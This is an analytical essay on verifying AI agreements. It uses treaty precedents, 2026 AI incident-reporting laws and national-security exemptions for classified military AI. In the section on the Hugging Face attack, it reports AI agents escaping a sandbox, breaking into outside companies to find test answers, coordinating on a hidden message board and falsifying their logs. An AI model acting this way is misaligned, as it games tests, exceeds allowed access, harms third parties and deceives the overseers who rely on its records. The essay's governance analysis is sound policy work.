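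Syria's new rulers gain almost nothing from concealment (v is close to zero), and the truth discredits their enemies. The OPCW also rewarded their cooperation by restoring Syria's rights in July 2026, though most of the problems remained unsolved. Russia's delegate complained that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame for the finds. The inspectors saw the weapons themselves, which matters because a new government may well exaggerate its predecessor's guilt, as Greece's finance ministry seems to have done with the hospital bills.

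### How secrets reach a treaty body

Insiders can reveal what a programme is for, which outsiders find hardest to learn. Pasechnik and Alibek did this for Biopreparat, and biologists did it for Soviet whaling. Employees might do the same for a secret AI project. But a defector may have a reason to lie, such as wanting money, asylum or a change of government at home. An Iraqi known as Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq and told it to German intelligence. The United States used the story to argue for war in 2003.

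Intelligence services can give inspectors satellite photographs, intercepted messages and records of suspicious purchases. In 1992 the IAEA's own samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States then supplied satellite images of what looked like hidden waste stores, and the agency's head showed them to its board in February 1993. When the agency asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so detection did not lead to compliance.

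Open sources are easier to share than secret intelligence. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly named a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and a few months later an American research institute published commercial satellite images of it. Anyone could check the images, though they showed only construction work and roofs.

A treaty body has to test any information it receives. In March 2003 the IAEA announced that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for both spy agencies and inspectors, but critical to effective verification.

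### Why governments hold back what they know

Governments often know about a violation but do not disclose it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that many would like to expose it but fear revealing how they found out. If a government publishes a photograph or a recording of a phone call, the violator may learn which satellite to hide from or which official to arrest.

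Suppose a government values exposing a secret factory at 30 and losing its source inside the factory at -100. If publishing what it knows has a 50% chance of revealing the source, the expected loss is 50, so the government stays silent. If telling a treaty body that keeps secrets well lowers that chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 10, and the government shares what it knows. Inspectors can then use the tip to decide where to take samples, and publish the results without mentioning the tip. The source is still at some risk, because when inspectors ask to see one unmarked warehouse, its owner can infer that someone informed them.

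Carnegie and Carson tested the argument with data on intelligence disclosures and the known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to interpret, because the agency also gained environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, and the end of the Cold War changed many governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

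Better protection for shared intelligence doesn't guarantee that states will share it in time. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that it believed was a nuclear reactor. The United States didn't brief the IAEA until April 2008, after Syria had cleared the site. Inspectors who went there that June found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Israel chose to destroy the building rather than leave it to inspectors, and might have done so even if the agency had kept secrets perfectly.

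Governments may also keep quiet about others' violations to protect the treaty. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how often others break it and by making the violator look more threatening to its rivals. A government that learns of its neighbour's secret programme may start one of its own.

A treaty body that relies on secret tips depends heavily on the few countries with large intelligence services. Those countries can choose which violations to report, and they have little reason to report their own or their allies'. The accused government can't examine evidence that the body has promised to keep secret, so it can dismiss the finding as a rival's invention. Other governments may not be able to tell whether the finding is correct.

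## What AI developers and governments report now

No treaty yet requires a government to declare the advanced AI systems it is building, so AI has no counterpart to Syria's list of chemical sites. Most existing reporting comes from companies. During tests by their developers in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into several outside organisations. Few reporting rules clearly covered these break-ins.

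### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Binding, and largest fine | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, a summary of training data and, for the largest models, reports of serious incidents | Yes; 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Yes; $1 million per violation | No |
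| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports of critical safety incidents | From January 2027; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Reports of critical safety incidents, and audits | Yes | From 2028 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Answers to a questionnaire on managing risk, which the OECD publishes | No | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and a board committee | No | Yes |

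The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the largest models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act exempts military AI, and it is less clear how far it covers models that companies are still testing.

California's law has been in force since January 2026 and is the model for the other two state laws. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law sets no particular standard for the framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

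Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, each report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from public records law. From 2027, the office will give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that names no company.

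Every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of "any assessment" they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They may propose a different reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer that does few assessments therefore has little to report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, companies have a reason to do it less rigorously or skip it.

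According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), only the state attorney general can sue for the $1 million fine. The fine is small for a company of this kind, but confidentiality may do more than the fine to encourage reports. Suppose a confidential report would cost a developer $1 million in staff time and awkward questions, while exposure would cost it $10 million in lost business plus the fine. The developer should report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the state published the report under the company's name, reporting would cost about $11 million and would make financial sense only if exposure were certain. However, confidentiality also prevents victims, journalists and researchers from seeing the report, so they can't contradict it.

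*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. So far the law relies much more on trust than on checking. It requires no audits, and California's Office of Emergency Services mostly has to work from what developers send it.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face attack

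In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Staff had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software libraries. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and escaped the sandbox. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

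| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The behaviour behind the attack begins during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model |
| 9 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents |
| 16 or 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
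| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The May date comes from a talk by two OpenAI employees that Fortune (2026) covered in August. Most of the July dates come from Fortune's report on OpenAI's own investigation. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI staff had found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

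OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly a day after it had the evidence, so there is little sign that it hid the attack once it knew. But report-and-review depends on the reporting party knowing the facts, and OpenAI learned of the attack late, after the victim did. A stricter deadline for reporting after discovery would not have helped, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack.

It is harder to judge what OpenAI should have known earlier. The company concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well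 the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Eurostat had worked under similar limits in Greece.

Even within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, about 700 of them had joined the attack, and agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Officers on the Soviet whaling ships knowingly falsified the records, but a developer whose agents alter the logs could file a false report without any employee lying. To trust such a report, a reviewer would want records that the agents could not reach, such as logs kept on a separate system or by the victim.

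### Why the law did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

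KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion is narrower, since OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They are less sure that the agents' conduct counts as deception, and they find the increase in catastrophic risk hardest to show, because nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited. They conclude that the law arguably did not apply, but they wrote in July, before METR and Redwood reported the falsified logs, which strengthen the case for deception.

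They also object more generally that a developer has to decide whether an incident shows deception or higher risk before it reports, even though the report is supposed to give officials the facts to decide that. This objection seems right to me as a matter of design, and it applies well beyond this case.

If a developer decides that an incident doesn't qualify for reporting, it files nothing, and nobody outside the company reviews the decision. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports at the emergency office could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that developers haven't reported incidents they should have.

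State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Nobody can test this claim, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but an auditor who came once a year might well have missed behaviour that began in May and peaked in July.

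OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposed wording, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Requiring monitoring addresses the right weakness, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But the requirement would not cover an agent that escaped and did damage without compromising confidential information.

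Arnold and Llerena go further and want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no one is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. To limit the burden, a developer could send a brief notice first and the details after it has dealt with the incident. They also want investigators to have the power to demand answers, since companies that volunteer information now attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. South Africa similarly complained that travel bans punished it for reporting the Omicron variant.

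### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and into three outside organisations. The Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, so some of the intrusions may have been more than three months old when Anthropic disclosed them. OpenAI had made its own disclosure nine days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Meta later made an incident public as well.

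The public learned of two other cases from someone other than the developer, as it had with Hugging Face. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which Mission Local describes as previously undisclosed. According to the American broadcaster VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

These cases can't show how often such incidents happen, because those that leave no victim to complain are the least likely to become public. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Other developers' models may not have escaped, or the companies may not have noticed or may have kept quiet. Because outsiders can't tell which, a company can stay silent at little risk, like the company managers Dye describes. A company that reports its own incidents may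 even look more dangerous than its rivals.

Published frameworks let outsiders check a company's conduct against its commitments. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company did not appear to have added the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. This is an allegation, and only the attorney general could take it to court. But the group was able to make it by comparing two of OpenAI's own statements, without access to the model or to anyone inside the company.

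### What transparency scores measure

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much computing power it used for training. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, but the researchers had changed the indicators, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

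A high score means that a company has answered many questions, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers are true, as with the whaling convention's perfect reporting record. The index also gives equal weight to subjects that differ greatly in their importance to an agreement on dangerous systems. A company could say nothing about the models it uses internally and lose only a few points.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of those companies may protect their weights well and prefer not to explain how, but the study could not distinguish them from companies that had broken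 the commitment.

Developers can also weaken or drop commitments before anyone tests them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that rates nine developers twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. A company that revises its framework like this can accurately report that it complies. This is a reason for caution about the White House accord, which is also voluntary. Its outside auditors could add a real check, but as in Gujarat, much will depend on who chooses and pays them.

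### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly the same except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

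Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

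The American part of that domestic system is limited. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so a report would have to go to a state first. California may pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. If the Hugging Face attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after finding the evidence, which is too slow for a warning meant to prevent a crisis. Because the attack did not qualify, if a similar one had hit a Chinese company, the US government could have learned of it from the Chinese government.

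Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules are mainly about attacks on an operator's own network, and it is unclear whether they cover a developer whose AI agents attack somebody else.

A government has the most reason to use the channel when the other side will notice the incident anyway. If an American AI agent disables a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing may suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick admission could prevent retaliation. Washington has less reason to report an accident that stays inside an American laboratory, because the report would reveal the laboratory's capabilities and mistakes to a rival. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

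The November statements added little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would give prompt notice of serious incidents, but gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He also expected the governments to share methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed in principle "to explore" a way of notifying each other, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one.

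The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described this as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Neither government has said what counts as major or offered to report on whether its forces comply.

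## National-security exemptions and classified AI development

The Soviet Union and Syria broke their treaties by leaving secret work out of their declarations. A national-security exemption makes the same omission legal. Governments have reported military fuel under special rules since the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and newer AI laws also exclude defence. In 2026 the American military pushed to put commercial AI models on all its classified networks, so an exemption in a future AI agreement could cover a great deal of work.

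### What Kyoto let militaries leave out

The Kyoto exemptions were narrower than many accounts suggest. In a decision reproduced by UNFCCC (1997), governments excluded emissions from national totals if they came from fuel sold to ships and aircraft on international journeys or from multilateral operations under the UN Charter, but still had to report both kinds separately. Emissions from other operations counted toward the totals of one or more of the participating countries. The historian Burkely Hermann, quoted in *National security and climate change* (2022), found from declassified American papers that the exemptions fell short of what the Pentagon had wanted.

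*Climate Treaty* (1997), an internal American memo, reports that the Pentagon asked for a blanket exemption for military operations and training, but no other agency supported it. The Pentagon then asked for an exemption for multilateral operations, which it thought included all overseas training. Other agencies preferred a narrower definition.

In March 1998, Steinberg, Stern and colleagues told President Clinton in *Climate Change/Military* that Kyoto exempted most multilateral operations, citing the 1983 invasion of Grenada as an example. The UN General Assembly had called that invasion a flagrant violation of international law, so a government that interprets its own exemption can evidently interpret it broadly.

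The Pentagon also wanted the United States to count the emissions of its overseas bases. According to the 1997 memo, this would have made the American target easier to meet because the forces abroad were shrinking. If the bases emitted 10 million tonnes in 1990 and 6 million later, including them would add a 4-million-tonne cut without any change at home. A party that can choose what to include may therefore benefit from reporting more, as well as from reporting less.

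Steinberg and colleagues attributed only 1.4% of US carbon emissions to the Defense Department, including 0.8% from its operations and training. That fits *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), an internal briefing that attributed 58% of the department's emissions to operations and training. Clinton's advisers recommended promising to exempt those activities from domestic emission limits as well. The main drawback they saw was "special pleading" from industries that would want the same treatment.

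### What governments report about their militaries now

The Paris Agreement technically removed the exemption but left military reporting voluntary, as Scientific American explains. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (Kinney, Weir and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of what goes missing to the reporting categories. Governments can report military fuel under two headings, one for buildings and one for vehicles, ships and aircraft, but both may also include civilian fuel. They can instead count military flights under transport and base heating under other sectors.

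Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes at home, including 2 million from its military, which emits another 1 million abroad. If the government reports the 2 million under transport, its total of 100 million is correct, but nobody can see the military share. The 1 million emitted abroad is missing from the total. An outsider who finds no military figure can't tell how much of the military's emissions the government has merged with civilian emissions and how much it has left out.

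The table shows what Kinney and colleagues found in the inventories that industrialised countries submitted in 2025.

| Military data in the 2025 inventory | Countries |
|---|---|
| Separate figures under both fuel headings | Germany, Hungary, Norway, Slovakia, Bulgaria, Cyprus |
| Military and civilian figures not properly separated | Britain and France, among others |
| No information on military emissions | Japan, Poland and Türkiye, among others |
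| No inventory submitted | United States |

China, India and Saudi Arabia, which follow looser rules, declare no military emissions, although together they spent over $480 billion on their forces in 2024. A draft text from the UNFCCC negotiations on the Paris reporting tables included an option to create a code, "FX", for developing countries that needed both flexibility and protection for business or military secrets. The code would have made such gaps harder to interpret, because readers could not have told whether a government lacked the data or was withholding it.

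Many Western military officials say they are as open as national security allows, according to The War Horse's *World military pollution in spotlight at UN climate summit*. Critics reply that governments already publish military budgets and purchases, and that anyone can track many naval vessels and military aircraft. Monthly fuel use at one air base could reveal preparations for an attack, but a national total published more than a year later would reveal very little. Security is therefore a much better reason for combining figures, which the reporting guidelines already allow, than for leaving them out.

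### How big is the gap?

Kinney and colleagues cite an estimate that militaries and their supply chains caused about 5.5% of global emissions in 2019. The estimate comes from Stuart Parkinson and Linsey Cottrell (2022), who give a range of roughly 3.3–7%. Few militaries publish usable data, so they extrapolated from those that do, and an error in those figures or in the assumed size of the supply chains affects the world total.

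The military emissions missing from national reports are probably well below 5.5% of the global total, although that figure is often taken for the missing amount. Most of the 5.5% comes from making weapons and other supplies, and a country that counts emissions from its steelworks already includes those from making the steel in its tanks. Parkinson and Cottrell attribute only about 1% of global emissions to the energy that militaries use themselves, and some of that is also in national totals under other headings. Nobody can calculate the unreported share from the published inventories.

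War adds emissions that have no reporting category. Kinney and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million tonnes for three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, including future reconstruction. Researchers could attempt such an estimate because fires, damaged buildings and troop movements are visible from outside, whereas most of the work inside an AI laboratory is not.

### Defence exclusions in AI law

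Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that people sell, deploy or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether an army or a private contractor does the work. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The article does not affect member states' powers over national security.

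The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion considerably. Under the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian use must comply, and so must a military system later used for ordinary policing or humanitarian work. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, whereas a neighbouring exclusion for scientific research mentions both systems and models. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU should therefore still have to meet the Act's duties for that model, even if armies also use it. But a model trained only for a defence ministry would probably never reach the market, so those duties would not apply.

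Article 3 of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence entirely. Parties also need not apply the convention to national security activities, such as an intelligence agency's use of surveillance software, but these activities must still respect international law, including human rights. Parties must report periodically on how they apply the convention, but their reports can omit both areas.

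The Kyoto Protocol moved exempt emissions to a separate line of the report, but neither of these AI laws has such a line. A developer or ministry that relies on the exclusion doesn't have to say so, and outsiders can't count how often the exclusion is used.

### Commercial models on secret networks

In February 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told AI executives that the military wanted their models available at every level of classification. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that the Pentagon wanted the companies to drop their usual restrictions on use. At the time, Anthropic's Claude was the only major chatbot available on classified networks.

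Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September. The article mentions OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok among the alternatives and describes versions tuned for military use. One company's refusal therefore did not keep AI off the secret networks for long.

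The models on these networks could at first read classified documents but not learn from them. In March, the Pentagon was planning to change that, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays MIT Technology Review. A company would place a copy of its model in an accredited data centre, where the model would train on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with security clearance. Officials wanted to test the method on unclassified data first.

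A model trained in this way could differ substantially from the public version, and few people at the company would be allowed to know how. However, these reports describe copies of commercial models, not a secret government project to train a frontier model from scratch. Government systems may also lag behind commercial ones. One anonymous official told Vincent that a job that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, though this is a single comparison and concerns a platform for unclassified work.

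### Secret tests for public models

Secrecy also affects how the American government checks models meant for the public. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reports that the review covers closed models but not those that anyone can download. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) adds that the tests and thresholds are classified. The rest of the framework is unclassified, but the White House has not published it.

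Officials briefed a handful of companies on the White House's AI framework in August and told them it would stay private. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry that firms left out of the meeting won't volunteer for a review they know little about. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that week that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures.

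Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares the government's secret reviews of AI models to secret car safety tests, but also gives reasons for the secrecy. The reviews give the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Publishing the exact questions could also let a developer train its model to pass them. Neither reason requires the government to hide which models it reviewed or whether they passed.

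The independence of the government's reviewers is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. If the United States shared the centre's test results under a treaty, other countries would have to trust tests they had never seen, reported by officials whose superiors might have an interest in the outcome.

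### What is known about China

Much less is public about military AI in China. The government's 2019 defence white paper describes warfare as becoming "intelligentised", and national policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related contracts from the Chinese military's published purchasing records for 2020. It found spending on uses such as drones, intelligence analysis and logistics, but the published records don't show what the military buys in secret.

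In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's downloadable Llama model for intelligence work. They tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogue records, a small amount for a large model. Their academic paper proves interest, but not that any unit uses the system.

No good public evidence shows how many advanced chips the Chinese military controls, whether it has trained a large model of its own, or what tests it runs. Outsiders would see the same lack of evidence whether China had no classified frontier programme or had hidden one well. Foreign intelligence services may know more, but they have the usual reasons to keep it secret.

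### What an exemption removes, line by line

A hypothetical agreement requires each party to report annually on the advanced chips it holds, its training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the results of its safety tests, and any serious incidents. Parties count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A clause lets them omit classified work. The table compares an invented country's full record with the report it may legally file.

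| Line of the report | Full record | Legal report |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held (H100-equivalents) | 1,000,000 | 850,000 |
| Training runs above the threshold | 14 | 11 |
| Safety test results | 14 new models, plus military versions | 11 new models |
| Serious incidents | 5 | 4 |

Although the missing chips are only 15% of the total, the classified programme could use them to complete many large runs a year without any appearing in the report. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 150,000 of them would perform about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in 19 days.

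The exemption removes three runs from the training line. Even without it, the agreement would miss most military versions of public models, because tuning a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A company might use 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and 10²⁴ to adapt it for an army. It would have to report the first step, but the second is a hundred times too small to report.

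Safety test results can mislead readers about models the country reports. Tests may show that a public model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but a military version on a secret network may have no such refusals, since it could be intended for carrying them out. Readers of the public model's results would learn nothing about the military version.

Incidents are the hardest category to keep separate, because an AI agent that escapes from a classified network may attack a foreign hospital or company. The victim would notice the attack, as Hugging Face did, but might not discover who was responsible. The government would have to reveal the programme to report the incident, and the exemption would let it stay silent when a warning would be most useful.

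### Why an exempt omission looks like a breach

Suppose chip makers' sales records show that a country bought a million H100-equivalents, but it reports only 850,000. When reviewers ask about the other 150,000, the government answers that the national-security exemption covers them. It would give the same answer if the chips were in an undeclared commercial data centre, which the agreement does not exempt. To check the answer, someone would have to inspect the programme that the exemption protects.

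An exemption can have a large effect on the evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 parties are hiding work they should report. Without an exemption, sales records might show a gap for 80 of those 100 and, because of lost paperwork, for 45 of the 900 honest parties. About 64% of the parties with a gap would then be hiding work.

Now suppose the agreement has an exemption and 60% of both groups run exempt programmes, which always leave a gap. Gaps appear for 92 cheats and 558 honest parties, so only 14% of the parties with a gap are cheats. The sales records are as good as before, but a gap that would have justified an investigation without the exemption is now weak evidence of cheating.

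### How work moves into the exempt category

An exemption can also encourage people to move work into classified programs. If reporting a project would cost a company $50 million in delays and lost secrets, and moving it into a classified contract would cost $20 million, the company has a reason to seek a military sponsor. A ministry that wants to avoid awkward questions can classify its own project at even lower cost.

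Whaling shows how a treaty exemption can be used for something other than its stated purpose. The whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. After a ban on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, Japan issued such permits to its whalers, who sold the meat. One later programme in the Antarctic set a target of about 850 minke whales a year. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for this programme were not for purposes of scientific research.

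The judges could compare Japan's targets with its research because Japan had disclosed its permits, plans and catches. Kyoto's separate line allows a similar check, because anyone who sees an exempt figure can ask whether it belongs there. If a government doesn't have to report exempt work, outsiders can't determine whether it has misused the exemption.

National-security exemptions would be easier to misuse with AI because classified and other work can share equipment. If a data centre used 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for classified work, an exemption for any site that serves national security would remove all 100,000 from the report. An exemption only for chips used exclusively for classified work, as the EU's wording suggests, would remove at most 5,000.

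### Are civilian reports enough?

Some proposals deliberately exclude military AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whether each country regulates its civilian developers properly. Certified countries could refuse to trade in AI products with uncertified ones. EU governments also excluded military AI from the AI Act, whose preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for it. Governments are more likely to join an agreement that doesn't expose their armed forces to scrutiny.

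The climate case partly supports this approach. An inventory that missed the 0.8% of emissions from American military operations and training would still be a good guide to climate policy. Regardless of what armies do in secret, reports of AI accidents would also help other developers, just as reports of near misses help pilots.

A single secret AI system could matter more than all the declared ones, whereas each undeclared tonne of emissions adds only slightly to the total. Accurate counts of Iraq's declared nuclear fuel did not reveal its bomb programme. Similarly, accurate reports on civilian AI could not reassure a government that feared a rival's secret breakthrough.

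For now, civilian reports give a rough idea of what American military AI can do, because the known classified systems are versions of commercial models. That would stop being true if a government trained its most capable models entirely in secret.

### Could parties declare classified work in confidence?

Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, expects many military uses of AI to remain secret and thinks outside audits are unlikely. She argues for enough openness about the most dangerous uses to make the world more stable, through a mix of binding commitments, voluntary measures and information exchanges. She cites as a precedent some states' disclosures of how many nuclear warheads and delivery systems they have. She warns that too much detail about how a system works could help an enemy feed it false data.

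In the example above, the country could report its total of one million chips without saying where any of them are or what they are used for. Reviewers could then compare the total with sales records, and a gap would again be a reason for suspicion. But if the country also published its civilian total of 850,000, anyone could subtract to find the size of the classified programme. A government unwilling to reveal that number would have to give one of the totals only to a treaty body that kept it secret.

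Whether a government would confidentially declare the size of a classified AI programme depends on whether the agreement penalises omissions. Suppose the government values keeping the size secret at 50, and rivals have a 20% chance of discovering it anyway. A confidential declaration adds an independent 10% chance of a leak, which raises the total risk to 28% and the expected loss to 14. If the agreement imposes a penalty of 100 for a discovered omission, the expected loss from silence is 0.2 × (50 + 100) = 30, so the government declares. If an exemption removes the penalty, the expected loss from silence falls to 10, which is less than the 14 from declaring, so the government stays silent.

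Earlier declarations of secret work have a mixed record. Nobody could inspect the Soviet biological laboratories, but nuclear inspectors can enter a site even if the government covers some of the equipment. Confidential declarations of classified AI work would also need someone who could check them.

### The case that no agreement can reach it

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why some technologies are hard to control through arms agreements. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to find a violation. If the technology is also widespread in a country's armed forces and economy, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI seems to meet both conditions, since the same chips can run a chatbot or software for planning air strikes.

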